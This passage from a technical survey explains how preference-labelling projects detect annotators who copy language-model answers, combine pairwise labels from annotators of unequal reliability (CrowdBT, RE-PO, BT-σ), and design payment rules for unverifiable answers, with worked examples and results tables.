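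Binary answers avoid the problem. All four differences have the same size, and as long as annotators agree more often than chance, they are positive for equal answers and negative for unequal ones. The project therefore doesn't need to learn which answers match. If we split the ties in the example between A and B by coin flip, the difference is 0.125 with a standard error of 0.007.

### Annotators who copy the same model

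Correlated agreement gives no credit to annotators whose labels are unrelated to the items. But a label copied from a model is related to the item, because the model used the item as input, and annotators who copy can even outscore honest ones.

Suppose careful people split 90 to 10 on half the items and 50 to 50 on the rest, and a language model always picks the popular response where there is one. With binary labels, two careful annotators score 0.16. A careful annotator and one who copies the model score 0.20, because careful people sometimes pick the unpopular response on the 90-to-10 items and the model never does. Two copiers score 0.50, the highest possible score.

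Real models agree with people often enough for this to matter. In *Chatbot Arena*'s check, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the experts' on 76% to 81% of comparisons, about as often as the users' votes did. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 crowdworkers to classify texts from 14 earlier papers. Agreement between models and the human coders closely tracked agreement among the coders, while the crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. Those labels were not preferences, but ranking annotators by such agreement would have put someone who copied a model's answers above many people who did the work.

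### Comparing only items that the model labels alike

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the part of the agreement that a language model could have produced. Whoever ordered the labels also has a language model label the items, then groups the items by the model's label. Correlated agreement runs as before within each group, with a separate table of matches for each. Annotators gain points for matching on the same item and lose points for matching on different items, with both comparisons made within the same group. The final score weights the groups by size.

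Within a group, someone who copies the same model gives nearly the same label every time. They match others on different items as often as on the same one, so the points cancel, as they do for a person who always answers "tie". In the example above, the scores change as follows if the copier's model gives the same verdicts as the requester's:

| Annotators compared | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on the model's label |
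|---|---|---|
| Two careful annotators | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| A careful annotator and a copier | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |
| A coin flipper and anyone | 0 | 0 |

The careful annotators lose half their score because the method removes all agreement that the model predicts, including honest agreement. The remaining score comes from differences that the model's label doesn't capture, such as which items are clear and which are close. If people split 70 to 30 on every item and the model always found the popular side, careful annotators would also score 0, and the method couldn't distinguish them from cheaters. Better models could therefore weaken the method. Zhang and colleagues limit it to tasks where human judgement remains the standard.

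Their strictest guarantee covers any form of cheating, but it requires that a cheater's label add almost no information about the correct answer or other cheaters' labels once we know the requester's label. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition by running five models three times on each item, and found that it generally failed. Two runs of the same model still resembled each other after the researchers accounted for the third.

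A weaker guarantee covers annotators who judge some items honestly and copy or guess on the others. It requires that, after accounting for the requester's label, the labels of two careful annotators depend on each other more than those of two copiers, or of a copier and a careful annotator. This mostly held when the requester used the same model as the cheaters, but it failed for GPT-4 on preference labels, where the remaining dependence was 0.256 between two runs of the model and 0.225 between two people. So neither guarantee covers annotators who copy GPT-4's preferences, although the method may still work in practice when most of a copier's partners are honest.

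The weaker guarantee also doesn't cover people who combine their own judgment of an item with a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two annotators raise their scores by each answering "no" only if their own judgment and their model's answer are both "no". For one choice of probabilities in this case, their scores rise by a seventh.

The requester usually won't know which model the cheaters use. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest result, because an honest annotator should do well under all of them. In most of their simulations, model labels for half the items were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement. But sorting by the model's label leaves less data in each group for learning which labels match. On a five-point scale there are 125 differences to estimate, and a project with 1,000 pairs of labels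 would average only 200 pairs per group.

### A test with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref's 10,461 graded comparisons and on 3,459 social media comments, each with five yes/no toxicity labels. They treated the original annotators as honest and replaced a random selection with three kinds of simulated cheater. Copiers submitted GPT-4's labels for all their items. Random cheaters drew labels in proportion to how common they were in the dataset. Biased cheaters gave the dataset's most common label 90% of the time and otherwise guessed. The share of copiers ranged from 0 to 20%, and the shares of the other two kinds varied at random over the same range.

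The results are given as AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen honest annotator above a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The worst tenth of the trials had AUCs at or below the figure in brackets.

| Method | Preferences | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.60 (0.40) |
| Agreement on answers that differ from the model's | 0.70 (0.45) | 0.89 (0.82) |
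| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.79) |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.89 (0.83) |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | 0.85 (0.77) | 0.91 (0.87) |

On preferences, every method except the conditioned one had trials in which it ranked cheaters above honest people more often than not. Dawid–Skene and ordinary correlated agreement did well with few copiers but got worse as the number grew. Dawid–Skene assumes that annotators err independently, but annotators who copy the same model share its errors.

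An AUC of 0.85 still leaves many mistakes. Suppose 20 of 200 annotators cheat, and the scores of cheaters and honest people follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that flags 5% of the honest annotators would wrongly flag 9 people and catch about 9 of the 20 cheaters. A low score therefore justifies a closer look at someone's work, but not withholding their pay.

Some of the original annotators may have cheated, which would make every method in the simulation look worse than it is. The simulation may also make the methods look better than they are, because the simulated cheaters were consistent and followed known rules, while most of the real cheaters that Fleisig and colleagues studied were hard to tell from honest annotators.

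### Is the graded format to blame?

Dawid–Skene scored 0.85 on yes/no toxicity labels and 0.68 on graded preferences, and it is tempting to conclude that grades break the binary methods. But the two datasets also differ in the task, in the number of labels per item (five against four) and in the number of items per annotator (about 73 against 180). GPT-4 may also resemble people more closely on one task than on the other. Zhang and colleagues' results for other copied models suggest that this resemblance matters a great deal:

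| Copied model | Preferences, Dawid–Skene | Preferences, conditioned | Toxicity, Dawid–Skene | Toxicity, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Gemma | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Phi | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

When cheaters copied any of the four weaker models, Dawid–Skene did very well on the graded preferences and poorly on the yes/no labels, the reverse of its results for GPT-4. It also matched or beat the conditioned method on preferences in all four cases. This suggests that the five-point scale was not the main problem, since Dawid–Skene should then have struggled whichever model was copied. More likely, the weaker models' preferences were so unlike people's that their copiers were easier to detect than GPT-4's. Before conditioning, GPT-4's labels were more closely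 related to an expert's than a second expert's labels were. The GPT-4 row is probably the best guide to what a project will face, because annotators can now copy much stronger models than any of these five.

One could measure the effect of the label format by rerunning the experiment on the same preference labels collapsed to two values. The simulated cheaters would have to be the same people giving the same answers in both runs, so the cheating would be simulated on the graded labels before they are collapsed. Grades 0 and 1 would then become A and grades 3 and 4 would become B, both in the annotators' labels and in the requester's model labels. Comparing each method's AUC trial by trial would show what the grades contribute, since the task, the annotators and the copied model would stay the same.

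Dropping ties leaves fewer labels per item, so the graded run should drop the same labels. Another graded run that drops the same number of labels at random would show how much of any change comes from having fewer labels per item. If Dawid–Skene's AUC rose from 0.68 to about 0.85 on the collapsed labels, the label format would largely explain its low score. If the AUC hardly changed, the copied model's resemblance to people would be the better explanation.

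### Anomalous voters on public sites

On a public voting site, visitors write their own prompts, so two visitors rarely judge the same item. *Chatbot Arena* instead compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. Its test scores how unusual each vote is, combines the scores over the voter's history, and checks the total against a threshold at five random moments.

To evaluate the test, the team picked 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 who seemed normal. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. The paper describes this as a true positive rate of 90%, but the true positive rate is 52% (13 of 25). The 90% figure is close to the test's precision, the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14). That precision depends on half the sample being anomalous. If 50 of 1,000 voters were anomalous,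 the same rates would flag 26 of them and 38 normal voters, although a false alarm rate based on one user in 25 is very rough.

The team found that the users its test missed behaved abnormally only some of the time. When two models are evenly matched, a random clicker votes just as the crowd does, so no refinement of such a test can tell them apart. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare models' answers to questions about scientific literature, adopted the same test. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) shows that automated votes could get past *Chatbot Arena*'s bot checks at the time, and recommends screening visitors before they vote and filtering suspicious votes afterwards.

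### When honest annotators are in the minority

Comparing annotators can reveal groups that agree among themselves, but not which group is honest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that if fewer than half the annotators are reliable, dishonest ones could form a group with the same pattern of agreement as the reliable group, but on shuffled items, and the labels alone would not distinguish the two. The requester then has to judge some items personally to identify the reliable group.

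The method needs only a few ratings from the requester, and that number doesn't grow with the number of annotators. It looks for large groups of annotators with similar ratings. If at least a fifth of all annotators are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The requester compares each group with a small random sample of their own ratings and keeps the one that matches best. The annotators' workload is a harder requirement. Under the proven guarantee, each annotator must provide eight times as many ratings if the reliable share halves.

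Steinhardt and colleagues designed this method to pick the best items from individual ratings, not from comparisons between responses. A preference project could still borrow the idea of auditing groups. If 30 annotators agree unusually closely, an expert can check a sample of their combined labels, which takes far less work than auditing each person. The project should interpret the expert's verdict carefully, because a group that disagrees with the expert may just have different taste, and a group that copies a good model may agree with the expert very well. To check for copying, the project should also compare the group's labels with fresh answers from several models.

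## Combining pairwise labels from annotators of unequal reliability

Even after a project removes the cheaters it can identify, the remaining annotators differ in care and skill. The simplest way to combine their labels is to take a separate vote on each pair. This doesn't use the information in comparisons that share a response, and voting can't help when a pair has only one label.

Suppose a prompt has five responses of similar quality and annotators compare each pair once, giving ten labels. Only one label compares A and B directly, but the labels comparing A with C and C with B give another estimate, because the score differences for those two pairs add up to the difference between A and B. This indirect estimate contains the errors of two labels, so it counts as half a direct label. The indirect estimates through D and E also count as half each. Together, the ten labels measure the difference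 between A and B as precisely as 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5 direct labels would. The Bradley–Terry model combines this evidence by finding the five scores that best fit all ten labels.

Comparing responses A and B indirectly, through a third response C, protects against some mistakes but not others. If a fluent falsehood makes annotators overrate C, the errors in the A-C and C-B comparisons cancel. But overrating A biases both the direct and indirect comparisons in A's favor.

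Annotators don't compare responses to different prompts, so the comparisons link only responses to the same prompt. But the annotators work on many prompts, so a model can estimate their reliability across prompts, along with the responses' scores.

### Reversed labels and blurred judgement

The best-known model of this kind is CrowdBT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013. If d is the difference between two scores and F(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability, an annotator picks the first response with probability

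qF(d) + (1 − q)F(−d).

The annotator forms a preference as the Bradley–Terry model describes, then submits the opposite label with probability 1 − q. With few labels, a response may win all its comparisons, which makes its best-fitting score infinite. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) describes how CrowdBT prevents this by adding a fictional response that wins once and loses once against every real one.

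Precision models instead multiply the score difference by an annotator factor β, which gives F(βd). β works like the attention factor θ from the discussion of gold questions, but it can exceed 1. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prefer this version for language-model judges because these judges rarely reverse their answers but often miss fine differences.

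| Score difference | Fully reliable annotator | Reversal, q = 0.8 | Imprecision, β = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Easy pairs show which kind of error an annotator makes. Telling the two annotators in the table apart, with a 5% chance of error each way, takes about 45 labels at a score difference of 6 and about 17,000 at a difference of 0.5. A project that filters out its easiest pairs therefore loses the pairs that best distinguish one kind of error from the other.

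The choice of model also determines how much a surprising label changes the scores. Suppose an annotator prefers a response whose score is 6 points lower than the other's. The slope of the loss measures how strongly this label pulls the two scores together. It is nearly 1 in the plain Bradley–Terry model and 0.47 in the precision model with β = 0.49, but only 0.007 in CrowdBT with q = 0.8, which in effect treats the label as an error. This makes CrowdBT robust to random clicks, but it also means that an annotator who honestly prefers the unpopular response hardly affects the result.

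### Separating carelessness from close calls

Unlike labels on unconnected pairs, linked comparisons can sometimes separate diligence from margin. An annotator with diligence η has a CrowdBT reliability of q = (1 + η)/2, so q = 0.8 corresponds to η = 0.6.

Suppose 73% of labels favour A over B, and 73% favour B over C. If all annotators are fully careful, each score difference is about 1, so A leads C by about 2 and 88% of labels should favour A over C. If all annotators have a diligence of 0.6, each difference is about 2 and A leads C by about 4, but only 79% of labels should favour A over C because 40% of the labels are coin flips. The labels comparing A with C therefore show which explanation is right.

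Telling 79% from 88% takes about 185 labels even if we know the other two percentages exactly, though a project can pool labels from many prompts. The calculation also relies heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula. If A is better than B in accuracy and B is better than C in tone, the differences needn't add up as the formula requires, and careful annotators could also produce 79%. Precision models can't make this separation, because doubling every score and halving every β leaves all their probabilities unchanged, so they give only relative precisions.

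### Annotators who lean to one side

Bugakova and colleagues' model, factorBT, also covers annotators whose choices sometimes depend on the screen layout. With some probability, the annotator judges the responses as in the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, the choice depends on features that should be irrelevant, such as which response is on the left. The model estimates how strongly each annotator reacts to each feature.

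Suppose an annotator judges 60% of pairs carefully and clicks left on the rest. For a pair with a score difference of 2, they choose the better response 93% of the time if it is on the left and 53% if it is on the right. With shuffled positions, the average is 73%, the same as for a coin flipper with η = 0.6, so CrowdBT can't tell the two apart. But this annotator clicks right only after judging the pair, so a model that uses positions can give their right clicks full weight. Bugakova and colleagues point out that removing every biased annotator would discard these labels. They report that their model produces more accurate rankings than earlier models on real crowdsourced data.

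The method can include other features, such as which response is longer, but these are riskier than position. Shuffling the responses makes position irrelevant to their quality. But careful annotators may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, and the model would then treat part of that preference as bias.

### How much does modelling reliability help?

Treating all annotators as equally reliable can distort the scores, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. Suppose half the annotators have β = 2 and the other half click at random. For true score differences of 1 and 3, the better response gets 69% and 75% of the labels. A plain Bradley–Terry model converts these shares into differences of 0.80 and 1.09, so the second difference appears to be 1.4 times the first when it is actually three times as large.

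Xu and colleagues observed this effect in simulations. With a plain model, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew. When the model gave each annotator an individual precision, coverage stayed close to 95% and the intervals were narrower. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if annotators differ in precision, modelling the differences gives strictly more precise scores in large samples. Both results assume that the precision model is correct.

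Real data gives a more mixed picture. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use the coin-flip version of CrowdBT, so an annotator's labels can lose their influence but never count in reverse. The model also starts with prior assumptions about scores and diligence, which stop it from drawing extreme conclusions from a few labels. Like the Dawid–Skene method, it alternates between two steps:

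1. Estimate the probability that each label came from a real judgement. If the annotator's η is 0.6 and the current scores give the chosen response a probability of 0.88, this is 0.73. If they give it 0.12, it is 0.26.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to update the scores, and average them for each annotator to update η, with an adjustment for the priors.

The researchers tested the model on comparisons of 28 image compression programs. Some annotators had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display. The table shows how often each method picked the winner of the official competition when they repeatedly drew new samples of annotators.

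| Annotators | Plain Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT | Coin-flip model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

The coin-flip model clearly helped with unscreened annotators, but screening helped every method more. Overall rankings hardly differed between methods. CrowdBT uses the same formula except that it allows reversal, so its worse results probably come mostly from the priors and the fitting. Aczel and colleagues used a simplified implementation of CrowdBT by Google. Their own model was no better than the plain one when there were few annotators or few comparisons per annotator. They disclose that two of them worked for Mabyduck, which sells such evaluations and paid for the study.

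In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed BT-σ, a precision model for language-model judges. It divides the score difference by each judge's σ, so β is 1/σ, and it fits the judges' probabilities instead of their choices. For each of 100 news articles, eight open models compared every pair of 16 summaries. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over four aspects of quality.

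| Method | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Average win probability, all eight judges | 0.452 |
| CrowdBT, all eight judges | 0.484 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry, all eight judges | 0.494 |
| BT-σ, all eight judges | 0.505 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry, Gemma-2-9B alone | 0.504 |

The improvement from the first row to the third more likely comes from a correction for position than from the consistent ranking that the Bradley–Terry model imposes, which is the explanation Qian and colleagues give. They describe this correction, averaging each comparison over both orders of the summaries, only for the Bradley–Terry methods. When every summary is compared with every other equally often, Bradley–Terry scores give exactly the same ranking as average win probabilities. Linking comparisons can change the ranking only when some pairs are missing or some judges see different pairs from others.

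Weighting the judges added another 0.011, and 0.013 on a dataset of dialogue responses. Eight weighted judges did no better than the best judge alone, although a team without human scores wouldn't know which judge was best.

### One label per pair

A reward model computes scores from the text, so what it learns from one pair affects its predictions for similar pairs, even if each pair has only one label. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses these predictions as a second opinion on each label. The paper mostly uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward of a response is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began.

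RE-PO assumes the same reversals as CrowdBT and repeats four steps:

1. Compute P, the current model's probability that the chosen response is better.
2. Compute the confidence that the label is correct, w = Pq / (Pq + (1 − P)(1 − q)), where q is the annotator's reliability.
3. Train the model on the label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w.
4. Move q a tenth of the way towards the average w of the annotator's labels in the current batch.

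If q is 0.8 and the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.9, the confidence is 0.72/0.74 = 0.97. If the model gives it 0.1, the confidence is 0.08/0.26 = 0.31.

Cao and colleagues say that low confidence reverses the direction of training. With these formulas, that happens only if q is below one half. When q is above one half, w is always greater than P, so the label still pulls the model towards the annotator's choice, but less strongly. In the second example, the pull is 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21, compared with 0.90 in ordinary training.

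Some of the labels to which RE-PO assigns low confidence do look wrong. It assigned a confidence of 0.037 to the label for a prompt that asked for a single number to classify a text about a film. The chosen response gave the right number, then invented and answered a long series of further questions, some of them incorrectly. The rejected response gave the number and a short explanation.

In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with four training methods on each of two language models. The data didn't identify annotators, so RE-PO used one reliability value for all labels. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, and the win rates were corrected for answer length. RE-PO raised the win rate in all eight combinations, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points. Label smoothing, a simpler method that discounts every label by the same fixed amount,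 did better than RE-PO in two of the eight.

The largest gain depended on the starting value of q. With DPO and the Mistral model, the win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% when q started at 0.9, but only to between 30.9% and 31.4% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. If the method reliably learned q from the data, the starting value shouldn't matter this much.

MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, which allowed a more direct test. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. We can't tell how much of this gain came from knowing who labelled what, because no run treated all annotators as equally reliable.

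### What happens to an honest minority

Whatever the starting point, RE-PO rated most MultiPref annotators as highly reliable and some much lower. Cao and colleagues interpret the low-rated annotators as noisy. But RE-PO measures agreement with the model, which has learned mainly from the majority, so annotators with unusual tastes could also get low ratings.

We can test this on the earlier example of an 80% majority that prefers short answers and a 20% minority that prefers thorough ones. Suppose the model has learned that 74% of labels favour the short answer, everyone's q starts at 0.9, and each round fully updates the model and the reliabilities. The minority's estimated reliability then falls from 0.90 to 0.78, 0.55 and 0.27 over three rounds. Once the estimate is below 0.5, a minority annotator's vote for the thorough answer trains the model to prefer the short one, as in the one-coin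 model. If the two groups had opposite preferences on only 30% of pairs, the estimate would settle at about 0.7, so the minority's labels would lose influence but not be reversed.

A project can prevent the reversal by never letting q fall below one half, but the minority's labels would still get no weight when the camps oppose each other on every pair. Cao and colleagues also warn that RE-PO may treat wrong labels as reliable if the model starts out badly misaligned. They checked the estimated reliabilities by reversing labels at random, and recovered the right values. Random reversals resemble carelessness, so these checks don't show what happens to annotators who consistently disagree with the majority.

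Precision models have a similar weakness. Qian and colleagues write that BT-σ rewards internal consistency instead of agreement with the majority. But the model estimates one set of scores for all judges, so a judge who consistently ranks items in the opposite order receives a precision of almost zero. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, no method can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

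Before it reduces anyone's influence, a project can use repeated pairs to check whether that person is consistent.

### Reliability that depends on the pair

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give each pair its own probability of a reversed label, without needing to know which annotator labeled it. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, predicts this probability from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their rewards. It alternates between updating this prediction and updating the language model.

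They tested it by reversing labels according to a rule based on such properties. The table shows how often the trained model ranked the originally preferred response higher on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% |

The method did better with 40% of labels reversed than with 10%, which suggests that it had learned the rule for reversing them. This rule was easier to learn than real errors would be, because the reversals depended largely on length and the method used length to predict them. Without added reversals, the method was 2.3 points more accurate than the best alternative, but judges preferred its answers no more often than those of ordinary DPO (66.9% against 67.0%). Even that run provides little evidence about human errors,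 because UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4.

Project staff should also be suspicious of a predicted reversal probability above one half. Annotators who stop reading long answers will guess, and guessing reverses at most half of their labels. If most labels on some kind of pair appear to be reversed, the annotators probably have a preference that the model doesn't capture.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents RGPO, a method that estimates how reliable the annotators are, infers a true label for each pair, and gives more weight in training to pairs on which annotators agree. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO gives better results than widely used training methods.

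Giving contested pairs less weight can make a reward model overconfident about them. If careful annotators split evenly on a pair, their individual labels train the model to give the two responses similar rewards. With less weight on that pair, the rewards depend more on what the model learned from other data, and one response may get a much higher reward than the other.

### Separate rewards for separate tastes

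A developer can let annotators or groups have different reward functions instead of treating dissent as unreliability. Xu, Tan and colleagues note that existing models of this kind, including some for RLHF, usually treat every comparison as equally reliable, so careless annotators can distort the estimated preferences.

When two groups of annotators disagree on every pair, fitting a separate reward for each group matches the labels no better than CrowdBT does with a reliability near zero for the minority. But CrowdBT gives the developer only the majority's reward, because it counts the minority's votes in reverse, while separate rewards preserve both preferences.

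If the camps disagree only on some pairs, we can use the labels to tell a minority annotator from a careless one. Suppose the camps disagree on the 30% of pairs that contrast a short answer with a thorough one. A minority annotator disagrees with the majority's choice on 90% of these pairs and 10% of the others, or 34% overall. A careless annotator with the same overall rate would disagree about equally often on both kinds. If each annotator labels 30 pairs, including nine that contrast short and thorough answers, we would expect the minority annotator to disagree with the majority on about eight of those nine and the careless annotator on about three. The careless annotator has only about a 1 in 900 chance of disagreeing on eight or more. The project has to choose the kind of pair in advance, because a search through many kinds will find some pattern by luck.

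The number of labels needed per annotator depends on how far the rewards are personalized. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of properties, such as length and warmth, and the two responses typically differ by one unit in each. With n labels, the standard error of one person's weight is at best 2/√n. A weight of 0.5, which would turn a 50-50 choice into 62-38, is therefore two standard errors from zero after 64 labels. HelpSteer3's 20 to 30 labels per person are too few to estimate such a weight reliably, while MultiPref's average of about 180 would be enough for a few of them. Fitting a whole language model to one person's labels would take far more.

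Assigning people to groups with known rewards takes less data. If members follow their group's taste 90% of the time, the majority of a person's labels on three pairs that the groups rank oppositely identifies the right group 97% of the time. If they follow it only 70% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 15 such labels. If the groups disagree on only 30% of pairs, each person needs to label about 10 pairs in the first case and 50 in the second.

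The project must also learn the groups' rewards, which depends on the size of the smallest group. A 20% minority in MultiPref would have about 45 annotators and 8,000 labels. In a project with 20 annotators, a 20% minority would have four, and one careless annotator among them could noticeably distort the group's reward.

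## Paying for answers that cannot be verified

Audits and detection scores measure the quality of labels after annotators give them. Once pay depends on such a score, annotators have a reason to label in whatever way raises it, which may have little to do with judging carefully.

### Why paying for agreement backfires

Suppose a project pays annotators whenever their label matches a random colleague's. An annotator who prefers the thorough answer but expects 80% of colleagues to choose the short one can expect to be paid 20% of the time for labeling honestly and 80% of the time for choosing the short answer. Annotators can also earn more as a group by all following the same simple rule. If careful people split 70 to 30 on every pair, two honest annotators match 58% of the time, but if everyone picks the longer response, they match every time without having to read either one.

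Della Penna and Reid (2012) prove in *Crowd & Prejudice* that no method relying only on the annotators' labels can rule out annotators reporting a shared prejudice instead of what they know. In their model, annotators want to look well informed so that the project keeps hiring them. Some know something about the right answer, others don't, and all of them share a prejudice, a cue unrelated to the right answer. In a translation task, the prejudice might be to choose the word that sounds most like the original. Bilingual annotators know better, but if they expect everyone else to go by sound, they have a reason to do the same.

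Della Penna and Reid find three equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. In the first, which detection methods need, informed annotators answer truthfully and the others guess at random. In the second, everyone guesses at random, but this stops being stable as soon as two people start using the prejudice. In the third, everyone reports the prejudice.

The proof compares two projects. In one, everyone is informed and honest. In the other, everyone reports a prejudice that happens to produce the same pattern of labels. Any method that uses only the labels must approve both projects or reject both, so it is wrong about one of them.

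A few gold questions are enough to remove the bad equilibrium, but only if the prejudice leads to wrong answers on them, so that annotators who report it contradict the known answers. The project can then judge other annotators by whether they agree with those it has already identified, provided that their items overlap. Knowing the prejudice also removes the bad equilibrium, and this may be easier for preference labels, since a project can compute which response is longer and collect the choices of several language models. The paper reports no experiments and does not establish which equilibrium real annotators would settle on.

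### Why earlier payments don't fit comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, which deducts points when two people's answers to different items match, began as a payment rule. It pays people well for always picking the longer response, because two people who do so match on every item they share, while their answers to different items match only about half the time.

The scheme also assumes that items are alike and independent, so that matches between two people's answers on different items show how often they agree by luck. Comparisons that share a response break this assumption. Suppose careful people agree on the order of three responses, and every order is equally likely. Their answers to "A or B?" and "C or B?" match, with both picking the first-named response or both picking the second, whenever B ranks best or worst, which is two cases out of three. If the form asks "B or C?" instead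 of "C or B?", the answers match in one case out of three. The deduction for lucky agreement therefore depends on which response the form names first.

### The bonus-penalty payment

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) turns this dependence into a payment rule. Suppose Maya compares A with B, Noah compares C with B, and Olga compares C with A. Two labels match if both favour the first-named response or both favour the second. Maya gains 2 points if her label matches Noah's and loses 2 if it matches Olga's.

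If Maya prefers A to B, this suggests A is good and B is weak. A third response is then more likely to beat B than A, so Noah is more likely than Olga to choose the first-named response, as Maya did. The next table shows what Maya earns for answering honestly when everyone sees the same order and makes no mistakes.

| Order, best first | Maya: A or B? | Noah: C or B? | Olga: C or A? | Maya's payment |
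|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | first | second | second | 0 |
| A, C, B | first | first | second | 2 |
| C, A, B | first | first | first | 0 |
| B, A, C | second | second | second | 0 |
| B, C, A | second | second | first | 2 |
| C, B, A | second | first | first | 0 |

She earns points only when C falls between A and B. If the six orders are equally likely, she averages 2/3 of a point by answering honestly, −2/3 by reversing every answer, and 0 by flipping a coin.

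A payment can be −2, 0 or 2, and few annotators would accept a job where they might owe money. Chen and colleagues suggest adding 1 to every payment so that it is always 0 or 2, but the lowest payment would then be −1. Adding 2 makes the possible payments 0, 2 and 4.

Maya needs to label only one pair, and nobody else has to label it. But the project must also have labels comparing some third response with both responses in her pair. A project that collects all ten comparisons among five responses already has these labels. For a project that lacks them, adding the missing comparisons can multiply the work by up to six. The method can't work with only two responses per prompt.

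### What honesty requires of the responses

When people's judgements vary, the rule relies on strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then the share who prefer A to C is larger than either of those two shares. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies it because score differences add up.

To see why the condition matters, write m(A, B) for the margin of A over B, which is positive if most people prefer A. If everyone is honest, Maya's average payment for a given set of responses is

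m(A, B) × (m(C, B) − m(C, A)).

Suppose A is more popular than B. If C is the weakest, it loses to both, but more heavily to A. If C is in the middle, it beats B and loses to A. If C is the strongest, it beats both, but B more heavily. C therefore always does better against B than against A, so the payment is positive. If B is more popular than A, both factors are negative, so their product is still positive.

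The weaker condition that a majority of people prefer A to C isn't enough. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, 90% of people choose the better of two neighbouring responses, but only 60% choose the best over the worst. An annotator then earns −0.21 on average for answering honestly and 0.21 for reversing every answer.

Even when the condition holds, the payments are noisy. For three responses whose Bradley–Terry scores are spaced one point apart, a careful annotator with careful colleagues earns an average of 0.33 per comparison, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Over 100 separate comparisons, the careful annotator earns about 33 points, give or take 13, while a coin flipper earns 0, give or take 13. The rule will usually pay the careful annotator more, but it takes many comparisons to detect small differences in diligence.

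Chen and colleagues prove that an annotator does best by answering honestly when the other annotators do. They also show that when all annotators use the same strategy, no strategy pays more than honesty, and the only other one that pays as much is for everyone to reverse their answers.

The proof assumes that annotators have only their own preference between the two responses to go on, but a shared prejudice gives them something else. If everyone picks the longer response, their choices put the three responses in a consistent order, and each annotator earns 2/3 per comparison, as in the table. That is twice what careful annotators earned in the noisy example. The 2012 impossibility result therefore still applies, and a project that uses this rule still needs gold questions.

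### The sushi and Last.fm tests

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women aged 30 to 49, a fairly uniform group chosen so that the data would better fit their assumptions. They derived comparisons from the rankings, treated these comparisons as honest, and averaged 100 random payments per person.

The average payment was 0.137, and 76% of the women had a positive average. When the researchers replaced all answers with coin flips, about half had a positive average. When only one person switched to coin flips, that person also tended to earn less. The results were similar for all 5,000 people in the dataset, without any selection: the average was 0.138, and 78.5% were above zero. Strong transitivity held for 69% of the sushi triples in the selected group, so the rule can tolerate some violations.

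About a quarter of the women had a negative average payment for their honest answers. Much of this is due to chance, because averaging only 100 payments would leave about 16% of the women below zero even if everyone's expected payment were 0.137. The others with negative averages may well have had unusual tastes. Any woman whose average was negative would have earned a positive average of the same size by reversing every answer.

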